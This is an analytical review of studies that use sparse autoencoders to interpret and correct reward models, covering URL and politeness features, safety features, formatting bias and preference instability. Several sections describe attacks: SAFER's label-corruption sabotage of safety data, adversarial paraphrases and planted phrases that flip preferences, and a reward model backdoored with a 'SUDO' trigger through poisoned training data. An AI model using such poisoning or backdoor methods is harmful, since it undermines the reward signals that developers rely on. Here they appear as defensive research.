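### Unusual answers and a weak model

Based on these counts, nostalgebraist raised a further objection and suggested checking how the model handles the 199 pairs where the URL rule gives the wrong result. The model might get them wrong. It might get them right because other features outweigh the URL features, or because the URL features are less active there and respond to something more specific than a URL. The SAE could also have failed to learn the features behind the correct predictions, though this was less likely. If the model handles these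 pairs well, the hand-edited answers may show only that it fails on text unlike its training data, not that its judgements on ordinary text are crude.

Riggs agreed that this was the most likely explanation for the thanks. He had not checked, but as far as he knew the assistant in the HH data never thanked itself and then accepted the thanks. It said things like "My pleasure" after the user had thanked it. The features may therefore detect polite replies and have also responded to a strange imitation of one.

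The objection is weaker for the other phrases. The rise from 4.79 to 6.02 was for an answer in the dataset, and more than a thousand pairs contain a URL in only one answer. But Riggs's URLs were fake, and the model may treat real URLs in the data differently. Examining the 199 pairs would have helped to settle this, but nobody in the thread reported doing so.

Failures on unusual text can also do harm, because a policy in training can move towards whatever raises its score. One reader took the results as a reason to keep a trained policy close to its starting point, which is the purpose of the KL penalty. The reader still found it odd that the reward model was so bad, since it had learned from human judgements by ordinary supervised training.

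The writer Gwern Branwen thought the features looked very superficial. Penalising URLs in general seemed wrong to him, because language models have memorised many useful ones. He asked whether SAEs can express only simple features and so miss more complex computations that compensate for them, or whether preference learning is really that crude. He also wondered whether ChatGPT's reward model has a feature that simply rewards rhyme.

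Another commenter guessed that this reward model was "just very dumb" and said they would be very surprised if a ChatGPT reward model had the same faults. Riggs also attributed the faults mostly to the model and its data. He thought that the HH data was inconsistent, that the model was poor at separating chosen from rejected answers, and that GPT-J was too small to have very complex features. On average, the model scored the chosen answer only 1.04 points higher than the rejected one, less than the effect of ablating "I don't know" in the example above. Riggs added that the model had not trained on about the first 20,000 of the 156,000 pairs, and that the average gap rose to 1.36 without them.

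Those two averages are hard to reconcile. For the overall average to be 1.04, the gap on the 20,000 unseen pairs would have to be about −1.1, meaning the model scored the rejected answers higher on average. A model that had learned nothing would average about zero. Perhaps one of the figures is wrong, or the labels in that part of the data were different in some way. If the figures are right, the model had learned preferences that failed badly on new pairs, and its features are weak evidence about reward models that work.

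Riggs also accepted some of the criticism of SAEs. He compared the URL features to the days of the week, which some language models represent as points on a circle. An SAE tends to split such a circle into separate directions, and he thought a better method would keep the group together. Such splitting would explain why so many features respond to pieces of a URL, but not why URLs lower the reward.

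The data explain that better, because when only one answer had a URL, people chose the other one 83 per cent of the time. Training on these pairs would push a model of any size towards penalising URLs. Perhaps people disliked links that the assistant had invented. A stronger model might recognise some real addresses and penalise only the invented ones, while a weaker one would have to treat them all alike. Training a stronger language model on the same pairs, and the old one on better pairs, would show how much the model and the data each contribute.

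Riggs and Brinkmann's results therefore describe one weak, early reward model. They cannot show whether current reward models penalise URLs or reward empty concessions. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies SAEs to reward models using safety-oriented preference data. *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation*, from the Hugging Face account Shunchang, provides gated SAEs for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, trained on the harmlessness part of the same HH data.

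## Safety features, and reward models built on sparse features

Riggs and Brinkmann began with features that changed the score and then tried to work out what each one meant. Three studies from 2025 instead started with a property that developers care about, such as safety or truthfulness, and used preference pairs to find the SAE features associated with it. All three came mainly from the University of Science and Technology of China, and two share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

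### Ranking features by the answers that activate them

For SAFER, Li and colleagues trained two standard reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs on safety, starting from Llama language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In a typical pair, the user asks for a named person's credit card details, the chosen answer declines and the rejected answer supplies them. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the residual stream, three quarters of the way through the network. They trained it first on web text, then on only the last token of each sentence in the safety pairs. They reasoned that safety depends more on what a passage means than on single words, and that the closing punctuation mark tends to carry information about the whole sentence.

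To rank the features, they added up each feature's activations over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets 200/500, or 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 0 would get a perfect 1 without C, although it is hardly ever active. With C it gets 0.03.

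A feature can separate chosen from rejected answers for reasons unrelated to safety. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate each top-ranked feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, based on texts that activated the feature. They kept only features rated 5, and used 32 of them. They also had people rate 500 randomly chosen features using the same texts. People and GPT-4o gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed by more than two points.

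The features more active on chosen answers included ones for refusing to help with illegal acts, protecting personal data and avoiding stereotypes. Those more active on rejected answers included ones for insults and cybercrime.

The rating does not distinguish unsafe content from refusals, because the instructions assign a 5 to "unsafe content or refusal". It measures whether a feature concerns safety, and only the sign of s indicates whether the feature is linked to safe or unsafe answers. For some features, the sign conflicts with the description. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, has an s of 0.59, so it is more active on chosen answers, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The annotators presumably did not prefer such content, so the feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that names the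 harm.

Feature 11702 has the opposite problem. It is listed among the unsafe features as "harmful or unsafe content", but GPT-4o and the human annotator both described it as covering texts that urge people to avoid harm. In one of its example pairs, the user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen answer explains the move, and the rejected one refuses because it is "not a safe or positive activity". Perhaps the feature responds to moralising, which annotators disliked when nobody was in danger.

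### Retraining on altered and cleaned data

Li and colleagues then tested whether the 32 features identify the data from which a reward model learns about safety. For each answer, they added the activations of the safe features, subtracted those of the unsafe ones and divided by the answer's length. The pair's safety score was the difference between the values for the chosen and rejected answers.

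In one experiment, which simulated sabotage, they used these scores to select a small share of the training pairs, corrupted the labels and trained a new reward model. For comparison, they selected pairs at random, by the gap between the two answers' rewards, or by ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They measured accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. With clean data, the smaller model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat. With corrupted labels it scored as follows:

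| How the pairs were selected | Safety, 0.5% of pairs | Safety, 5% of pairs | Chat, 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Corrupting half a per cent of the data, only about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy by nine points. The larger model's safety accuracy fell from 94.9 to 86.9 with the same share corrupted and to 75.1 with 5 per cent, while its chat score stayed above 90. Other SAE settings also worked, some better at 5 per cent.

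This is good evidence that the features are useful for finding safety data. The GPT-4o-mini row also allows a comparison between SAE features and a model that reads the text, which Riggs and Brinkmann's post lacks. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, but the fall in its chat score suggests that its ratings tracked general quality more than safety, and different instructions might have helped. Li and colleagues did not try a linear probe for refusals or a simple search for "I cannot", either of which would be a harder baseline to beat.

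The second experiment removed the lowest-scoring pairs instead of corrupting any. Removing 4 per cent worked best, raising safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing the same number of pairs at random gave 93.0 and 94.3.

Gains this small are hard to separate from chance. Randomly corrupting half a per cent of labels raised the smaller model's safety score by 0.9 points, which is very unlikely to be a real benefit. The result for removing 8 per cent of the larger model's data also differs between two of the paper's tables, at 95.95 in one and 94.83 in the other.

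Some of the removed pairs may also be good ones. Removing one pair with a negative score makes sense, because the chosen answer explains how to misuse someone's personal information and the rejected answer advises against it. In another, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen answer gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses to help harm living beings. The annotator was right here, and deleting such pairs removes evidence that needless refusals are bad.

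Both experiments changed the data without changing the original network, so they could have produced the same results if the SAE detected safe text well but the original reward model did not use what it detected. To address this, Li and colleagues ran a small test in which they multiplied the activation of one safety feature by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. The chosen answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs.

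They conclude that the feature is a safety-specific mechanism rather than a correlated signal. The first figure shows that the score depends on this direction. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying an inactive feature by five leaves it at zero. They didn't amplify an unrelated feature for comparison, and they didn't test the other 31 features this way. They call the result preliminary.

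### A score that is a sum of features

In an ordinary reward model, the layers above the SAE can combine features in ways that the features' labels don't show. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed those layers. They first trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama language model that was not yet a reward model, again using the last tokens of sentences. They then froze the SAE's encoder and put a reward head directly on its output. The usual Bradley-Terry training on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs adjusted only the head and the layers below the SAE.

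The result, which they call SARM, scores an answer from the SAE's coefficients at the answer's final token:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. GPT-4o labelled the features using texts from a separate preference dataset.

The following example uses weights and labels from Zhang and colleagues, but its activations are invented. A user asks how to read a colleague's private messages. Answer A explains how, and answer B declines and suggests talking to the colleague.

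| Feature label | Weight | Activation on A | Added to A | Activation on B | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 1,000 | −0.88 | 100 | −0.09 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 0 | 0 | 900 | +0.64 |
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | 200 | +0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | −0.72 | | 0.55 |

The gap of 1.26 points implies a probability of 0.78 that a judge prefers B. A developer can double the weight for ethical considerations without retraining, which raises B's score to 1.18, leaves A's unchanged, and increases the probability to 0.87. The example also shows that the weights alone don't rank features by importance, because how much a feature varies matters too, as with the spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' study.

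Doubling a feature's weight affects every text on which the feature is active, whatever the feature's label. One of the three texts that Zhang and colleagues print for "Ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An answer about baking bread that ended with this sentence could gain as much from the change as the refusal did. Texts for the features "Guidance and support" and "General advice" end in "Take care!" and "Happy reading!" Some of these features may partly detect the friendly endings of chatbot answers, much as the features Riggs found responded to "No problem!" Adding such endings to a varied set of answers would be a simple way to test this.

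Zhang and colleagues ranked the features on safety pairs with the method from SAFER, then multiplied the top feature's weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, a newer and broader benchmark, the scores of chosen answers to safety prompts shifted upwards, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved.

They take this as proof that the features are causally controllable, but that is true by construction in this architecture, because changing a weight always changes the score by the change in weight times the activation. The experiment measures where the feature is active, and it usefully shows that a feature chosen on one dataset still picks out safe answers on another. But the group of other scores mixes rejected answers to safety prompts with answers on every other subject, so a shift in a small part of it, such as answers with polite endings, might not be visible.

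The accuracy of SARM was better than one might expect from a model that gives up half of its layers. These are some of its results on RewardBench 2, where "ties" are questions with several correct answers:

| Reward model | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| SARM with a random encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
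| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 72.2 | 80.8 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 85.4 |

The Skywork model is the closest comparison, since its developers also made SARM's training data. SARM is 1.8 points ahead overall, mostly because of its score on ties, but it is behind on factuality and safety. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2.

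Zhang and colleagues conclude that making the model interpretable does not reduce its quality. Their comparison with a random encoder supports a narrower claim, that pretrained features are better than a random layer of the same size. To measure how much quality is lost to interpretability, they would have to train the same half of the Llama model with an ordinary reward head on the same pairs, and they report no such run.

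The SAE learned its features from the activations of the original Llama model, but preference training then changed the layers that produce those activations. The encoder stayed frozen, so a feature may have come to respond to different text. GPT-4o labelled the features after preference training, so the labels should reflect any such change. Still, evidence that SAEs find clean features in ordinary language models does not automatically apply here, because nothing in preference training kept the features clean.

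### A small head on a general language model

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used general models from the Gemma and Llama families without further training, along with SAEs that other teams had already published for them. For each answer in a preference dataset, they recorded which features were active at the last token. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on preferred answers than on rejected ones, so a feature active on 60 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones would score 0.4. They kept the 128 features that leaned most towards preferred answers and the 128 that leaned most towards rejected ones.

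SparseRM then takes the inner product of the model's raw activation with the direction of each of these 256 features, rather than using the features' own activations. It feeds the 256 results to a small neural network that outputs the score. Only this network is trained, so the method needs less than 1 per cent of the trainable parameters of the reward models that Liu and colleagues compared it with. Training uses about 1,000 preference pairs per task.

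The accuracies below are for Gemma-2-9B on two safety datasets and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections on the 256 chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the chosen features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
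| The whole raw activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within three points of the selected features' accuracy. Selecting features still helps somewhat, removing between a fifth and a third of the errors made with random directions. But most of the accuracy doesn't depend on which features the method selects, so their labels cannot explain most of it. The information is evidently spread widely enough through the activation that many sets of directions capture it.

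The third row is a bigger problem for interpretation. Labels describe the texts on which a feature is active, but a network that takes those activations as input does about as well as one that takes random projections. The better version uses projections onto the feature directions. These are rarely zero and include parts of any other features that point in similar directions, so a label such as "negation" does not describe them.

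Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are nonetheless more robust than the whole activation. They used each reward model to filter pairs that a language model had generated, and trained the language model on the remaining pairs. The model trained on pairs filtered by SparseRM did better by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points on the three tasks. The two safety tests had 1,000 pairs each, so chance alone can easily move an accuracy near 80 per cent by a point.

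For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues looked up the ten most prominent features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and print four of the labels:

- "Concluding or summarizing statements"
- "Negation or disagreement"
- "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling"
- "WRONG, untrue remarks"

They write that these four features are directly associated with judging whether a statement is correct, and that the model has developed internal mechanisms for this judgement. Only the last label clearly fits, and summarising has no obvious connection with truth. A joke is often untrue, so the feature for joking could be a sign that the model has detected that a false answer is absurd, but it could equally be active because some false answers have a joking tone. The negation feature is also doubtful evidence, because the truthful answer to a question that invites a misconception will often deny something.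 A reward model could therefore do well on TruthfulQA by scoring denials higher, without using any factual knowledge.

The list doesn't show which features lean towards preferred answers and which towards rejected ones, so a reader cannot tell whether joking counts for or against an answer. Nobody removed these features to see whether accuracy fell, or tested the model on true answers written as jokes and false answers written as denials. The labels fit both a model that judges truth and one that relies on the style of the answers.

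### What a feature label proves

GPT-4o wrote the feature labels for SAFER and SARM, while SparseRM's came from a catalogue that was not made for this task. A labeller shown only texts that activate a feature will look for something the texts share and usually find it. GPT-4o summarised one SARM feature as having "a consistent pattern of diverse contexts". It found no significant deviations in the texts for the feature labelled "Derogatory and offensive", though one recommends living frugally and using aliases, which is suspicious but not derogatory.

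Human agreement with SAFER's ratings is limited evidence that they are right, because the people who checked them saw the same kind of texts as GPT-4o and could make the same mistake. Riggs checked his guesses on texts he wrote himself, and one guess failed. None of the three studies tested its labels that way.

These studies select features by contrasting good answers with bad ones, which adds to the uncertainty because the two groups also differ in other ways. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 samples of high-reward reasoning with 1,000 of low-reward reasoning, and the high-reward samples are longer. A feature that separates the two groups might respond to sound reasoning, or only to whether the solution is complete, which is the confound named in the title. Similarly, a feature that separates safe from unsafe answers might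 respond to the wording of refusals.

If amplifying a feature raises the score, the score depends on that direction, but the feature's label may still be wrong, because the effect doesn't depend on what the feature is called. Checking a label requires both intervening on the feature and testing predictions based on the label against new texts. SAFER and SARM each report an intervention on one feature, and SparseRM reports none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training offers "no guarantees that the features will align with human-desired concepts". Evidence from outside these studies bears on the broader question of whether SAEs are reliable enough for such work.

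Readable weights in SARM also reveal little about ordinary reward models. SARM and the Skywork model learned from closely related data, but Chen and colleagues' gridworld experiments showed that even repeated runs on the same task can differ in whether they pick up a spurious feature. A SARM feature that rewards polite endings would therefore only be a reason to test the Skywork model for the same fault. SparseRM is even less like an ordinary reward model, because only its small head learned to score answers, and its features come from SAEs that other teams trained on general language models.

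A developer could avoid the problem by training policies with SARM itself, because its weights would then describe the reward in use. Only SAFER's approach applies to existing reward models, and the features still pass through the layers above the SAE before they affect the score. *SteerRM* (2026) makes the related criticism that SARM and SparseRM build new reward models instead of correcting existing ones. Its own method suppresses features inside finished models.

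## Switching off features for formatting and for unstable preferences

*SteerRM* is one of three studies from 2026 that locate an unwanted influence in a finished reward model and suppress it while the model scores answers. It targets formatting, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* targets small edits that reverse a preference. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, target seven attributes of style, including length and sycophancy. (This is a different Liu from the first author of SparseRM.)

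All three methods raised accuracy on comparisons that the original models tended to get wrong. Such gains are easy to misread, because almost any disturbance of the scores raises accuracy on comparisons chosen because the model got them wrong. If a model gets every comparison wrong, choosing at random would raise its accuracy to about 50 per cent.

### Ten features for Markdown

Markdown is a notation for formatting text that uses double asterisks for bold and # signs for headings. A reward model has a formatting bias if it scores the same content differently with and without this markup.

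To isolate the markup, the *SteerRM* team had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then strip the symbols without changing a word. After filtering, they kept 500 pairs covering chat, reasoning, mathematics and code. They ran a reward model on both versions of each answer, used SAEs to turn its activations into features, and averaged each feature over the answer's tokens. They then ranked the features by

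score = mean difference / (variance of the difference + ε)

where the difference is the Markdown value minus the plain one. They rescale the mean and the variance to between 0 and 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2 scores about 4, while one with the same mean and a variance of 0.8 scores about 1. The rule therefore favours features that respond to markup consistently. It can also favour features that hardly respond at all, since a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.001 would score about 20.

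The team selected the ten highest-scoring features. When the reward model scores an answer, the method sets these features to zero, rebuilds the activation from the remaining ones, and passes the result to the next layer.

The SAEs came from a public collection trained on the base Llama-3.1-8B language model. They reconstructed the reward models' activations well in the first ten layers and badly in the other 22, so the search covered only those ten. Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3, and the researchers conclude that these models encode formatting bias in their early layers. The finding shows where the models detect markup. One feature in layer 0, for instance, is active on double asterisks in almost any context. But the models could turn this detection into a higher score much later, in layers the search excluded.

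The tests used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right answers with wrong ones. The right answer has the better formatting in the Easy part, the two are formatted alike in the Normal part, and the wrong answer has the better formatting in the Hard part. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after suppression:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
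| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| RewardBench 2, base Llama | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| RewardBench 2, instruction-tuned Llama | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1, as expected if the models relied less on formatting. Normal accuracy fell slightly in all six models, by 1.0 point on average. Overall accuracy therefore rose by only about half a point on average. QRM and URM are built on Skywork reward models, so these are not six independent tests. A seventh model, based on Gemma, gained 5.7 points on Hard and lost 4.3 on Easy.

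The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is a rough measure of the bias. It averaged 41.9 points before suppression and 29.5 afterwards, so about 70 per cent remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences in style, such as length, which the ten features were not chosen to detect. The method's stated aim is to shrink the difference in score between the two versions of the same answer, but the results include only accuracy, so they do not show how much it shrank.

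### How much depends on the choice of features

*SteerRM* argues that SAEs are necessary because a simpler method failed. That method subtracted a vector, the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, from the activations of every answer. Skywork's Hard accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent, but its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8 per cent and its Normal accuracy to 54.0 per cent. The paper explains that the vector mixes formatting with information about content.

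That may be true, but the simpler method was a weak baseline. It subtracts the same vector from plain and formatted answers, so in a linear network it would shift both scores equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. A fairer test would use null-space projection, which removes a different amount from each answer.

The researchers also varied the number of pairs used to choose Skywork's features. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features stayed the same, but the gain on Hard fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. With 50 pairs, three stayed the same, the gain was 0.8 points, and Normal accuracy fell by 4.6 points. They describe the results from 100 pairs upwards as comparable, which is true of overall accuracy but not of the gain on Hard. The smaller gains also suggest that the improvement depends on which ten features are zeroed, not just on zeroing ten features and rebuilding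 the activations.

The effect of those features depends on the reward model. When the team applied Skywork's ten features to Tulu 3, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9 to 54.2 and Normal accuracy from 73.8 to 63.4. Formatting cannot separate the answers in the Normal part, so the ten-point drop there means that the intervention also removed something Tulu 3 used to judge content. The features' catalogue labels also suggest that they mix formatting with content. For example, one feature that is active on bold and italic markers is labelled "references to data structures and functions used in programming".

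A smaller experiment tested the method on politeness. Riggs had found that an older reward model rewarded it. GPT-4.1 mini added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and coding comparisons. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0 per cent. Each change amounts to about ten comparisons. The paper doesn't give the model's accuracy on the original answers with these features suppressed, so the method may have raised accuracy in general instead of removing the effect of politeness.

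### Edits that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines instability as contradictory preferences in response to subtle changes that preserve an input's meaning. The researchers hypothesise that reward models rely too much on features that predict preferences in the training data but are easily upset by such changes. They call these unstable features and used three kinds of edit to expose them:

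- Paraphrase. The gradient of the score difference identifies the five most influential positions in each answer, and GPT-4o rewrites the text there. This repeats up to 15 times and stops as soon as the preference flips.
- Added phrases. The better answer gets a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and the worse one gets an endorsement. The researchers tried up to five pairs of phrases and stopped at the first that worked.
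- A trigger word. They inserted "SUDO" into the prompt. This tests a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in a reward model trained with 10 per cent poisoned examples.

They tested four reward models on 2,312 harmlessness pairs from the HH data and on answers to TruthfulQA questions. The flip rates below are percentages of the pairs that each model had ranked correctly before the edit:

| Reward model | HH: correct before edits | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by phrases | TruthfulQA: correct before edits | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by phrases |
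|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 | 14.4 | 60.0 | 99.4 |
| Poisoned 7B | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 63.6 | 27.7 | 23.9 |

The trigger word flipped 92.5 per cent of the poisoned model's correct preferences on HH and 96.9 per cent on TruthfulQA.

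These figures measure how often a determined search can change a preference, not how often ordinary rewording does. It is also doubtful that the added phrases preserve meaning. A warning that an answer may be harmful is a claim about the answer, and a judge who could not check it might reasonably give it some weight. The TruthfulQA figures are also questionable because three of the models ranked far fewer than half of the unedited pairs correctly. The researchers labelled a generated answer as the worse one if it differed enough from a reference answer, so some of these labels may be wrong.

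### Detecting and repairing the flips

To detect edited pairs, the researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each reward model and gave a small classifier the difference between the two answers' features in layer 12. On HH paraphrases, it distinguished edited from unedited pairs with 92 to 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 to 56 per cent for a classifier given the difference in raw activations. An SAE cannot add information to the activations it encodes, but subtracting its features can preserve details that subtracting raw activations loses. A classifier given both answers' raw activations, rather than their difference, would be a stronger baseline.

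The researchers tried two repairs. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activity is most abnormal on edited inputs. Residual correction leaves the reward model's computation alone and adds a second term to the score:

corrected score = original score + c(z)

Here c is a small linear function of the SAE features z, trained to restore the correct order on edited pairs and to stay near zero on unedited ones.

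For the poisoned model on HH, the researchers also ran steering with 200 randomly chosen features. Each figure is the percentage of flipped preferences that a method repaired:

| Edit | Selected features | Random features | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35.4 | 34.8 | 26.6 |
| Added phrases | 50.4 | 27.0 | 92.0 |
| Trigger word | 95.1 | 14.1 | 21.3 |

For paraphrases, switching off random features worked as well as switching off selected ones, so the repair rate is not evidence that the selected features were responsible for the instability. Every preference in this test was initially wrong, and disturbing the scores was evidently enough to correct a third of them. For the trigger word, however, nearly all of the effect depended on which features were switched off. The researchers draw the same distinction and suggest that paraphrasing shifts many features slightly,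 while a trigger strongly activates a few.

Steering also reverses correct preferences. On HH paraphrases, it repaired 29.5 per cent of the flips in the Llama-based Skywork model but reversed 14.2 per cent of its correct preferences on unedited pairs. At those rates, steering would do more harm than good unless an attack had flipped about a third of all pairs. It also lowered the Qwen-based model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to 59.6 per cent. Residual correction usually left accuracy on that benchmark unchanged or slightly higher.

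The repairs only partly carried over to new edits. On the Llama-based model, residual correction repaired 81.3 per cent of the flips caused by phrases like those it had trained on, and 68.7 per cent of the flips caused by new phrases. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, both SAE methods repaired 17.8 per cent of the flips.

### Giving a coordinate a name

An SAE's training objective does not assign length and confidence to separate directions. Preference pairs make this worse because attributes occur together. If the preferred answer is both longer and more confident, a single coordinate can represent the whole difference. After training, a researcher can look for the coordinate that best matches word count, but it may match poorly or also track other attributes.

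Liu and colleagues instead reserve a coordinate for each of seven attributes before training: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The encoder takes the difference between the activations of the preferred and rejected answers. Two kinds of supervision connect each coordinate to its attribute.

Training uses both natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites. For length, the program counts the words in both answers, and training rewards the length coordinate for correlating with the difference more strongly than any other coordinate does. A penalty discourages the other named coordinates from also tracking length. In the controlled rewrites, a language model lengthens or shortens an answer, and training pushes the length coordinate up or down accordingly. Any rewrite may leave traces of the rewriting itself, so an extra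 coordinate absorbs changes that the different rewrites share. For hedging, training uses only natural differences.

On held-out pairs, the named coordinates correlated with their attributes at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinates of an ordinary SAE. Even at 0.55, a coordinate accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in its attribute. Without the natural differences, the average correlation fell to 0.17. Without the rewrites, the coordinates moved in the right direction on 75 per cent of test rewrites instead of 99. The network also has only 256 coordinates for activations with 4,096 entries, and half of them are active at once, whereas SAEs normally have many more features than entries and very few active.

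### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer uses the coordinates to edit the reward head and leaves the rest of the network alone. For each attribute, it computes C, the covariance between the final activation h and the attribute's coordinate over many ordinary answers. It then changes the head's weights w to

w′ = w − λ (w·C / ‖C‖²) C

With λ at 1, the score no longer covaries with the coordinate on those answers. Smaller values weaken the covariance, and values above 1 reverse it. The method picks the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out source pairs by no more than two percentage points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they covary with the scores and how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. This requires the dataset's answers but not its preference labels.

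The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five reward models. RRM is an existing method that retrains the model on additional pairs:

| Benchmark | Original | RRM | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard part | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The largest gain is the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 per cent. For one model on this benchmark, the method set λ to 1.5 for length, which reverses the link between score and length coordinate at half its original strength. Some of the gain may therefore come from a new bias against length. The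 two-point limit on source pairs restrains this, but the results omit the Easy and Normal parts of RM-Bench, where a reversed bias would be visible.

The policy experiments are better evidence of a practical benefit, and neither of the other studies trained a policy. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models, each once with the original version of one reward model and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 held-out prompts. For Qwen3-4B, 74 per cent of answers were unnecessarily wordy with the original reward and 58 per cent with the edited one, and quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For Llama-3.2-3B, wordiness fell from 70 to 55 per cent with no change in quality. Sycophantic answers fell from 8 to 4 for Qwen and from 11 to 3 for Llama, but these counts are small.

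### Whether the suppressed feature caused the preference

As with the feature that SAFER amplified, a change in the score does not confirm a suppressed feature's label. The intervention can also remove other things, and an improvement may come merely from disturbing the scores. Separating these possibilities takes controls, and the studies ran different ones:

| Study | Random features | Matched features | Held-out data |
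|---|---|---|---|
| *SteerRM* | None reported | None reported | Chose features on synthetic pairs and tested on RM-Bench |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | 200 features, on one model | None matched for activity | 30 per cent of pairs; new phrases and a new paraphraser, on one model |
| BiasReducer | No random directions reported | Ordinary SAE coordinates matched to each attribute | Removed source prompts that overlapped with the benchmarks, but chose edits using the benchmarks' unlabelled answers |

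The trigger-word result is the strongest causal evidence in the three studies. The researchers knew what caused the flips because it had been planted in the training data, and switching off the selected features repaired far more flips than switching off random ones. Random features may often be inactive, which would make them a weak control, but both sets left about 96 per cent of unedited preferences intact, so the selected features did not succeed merely by disturbing the model more. Residual correction provides no comparable evidence, however many flips it repairs, because it never changes the features that the reward model uses and could offset an error using any feature that happens to accompany the edit.

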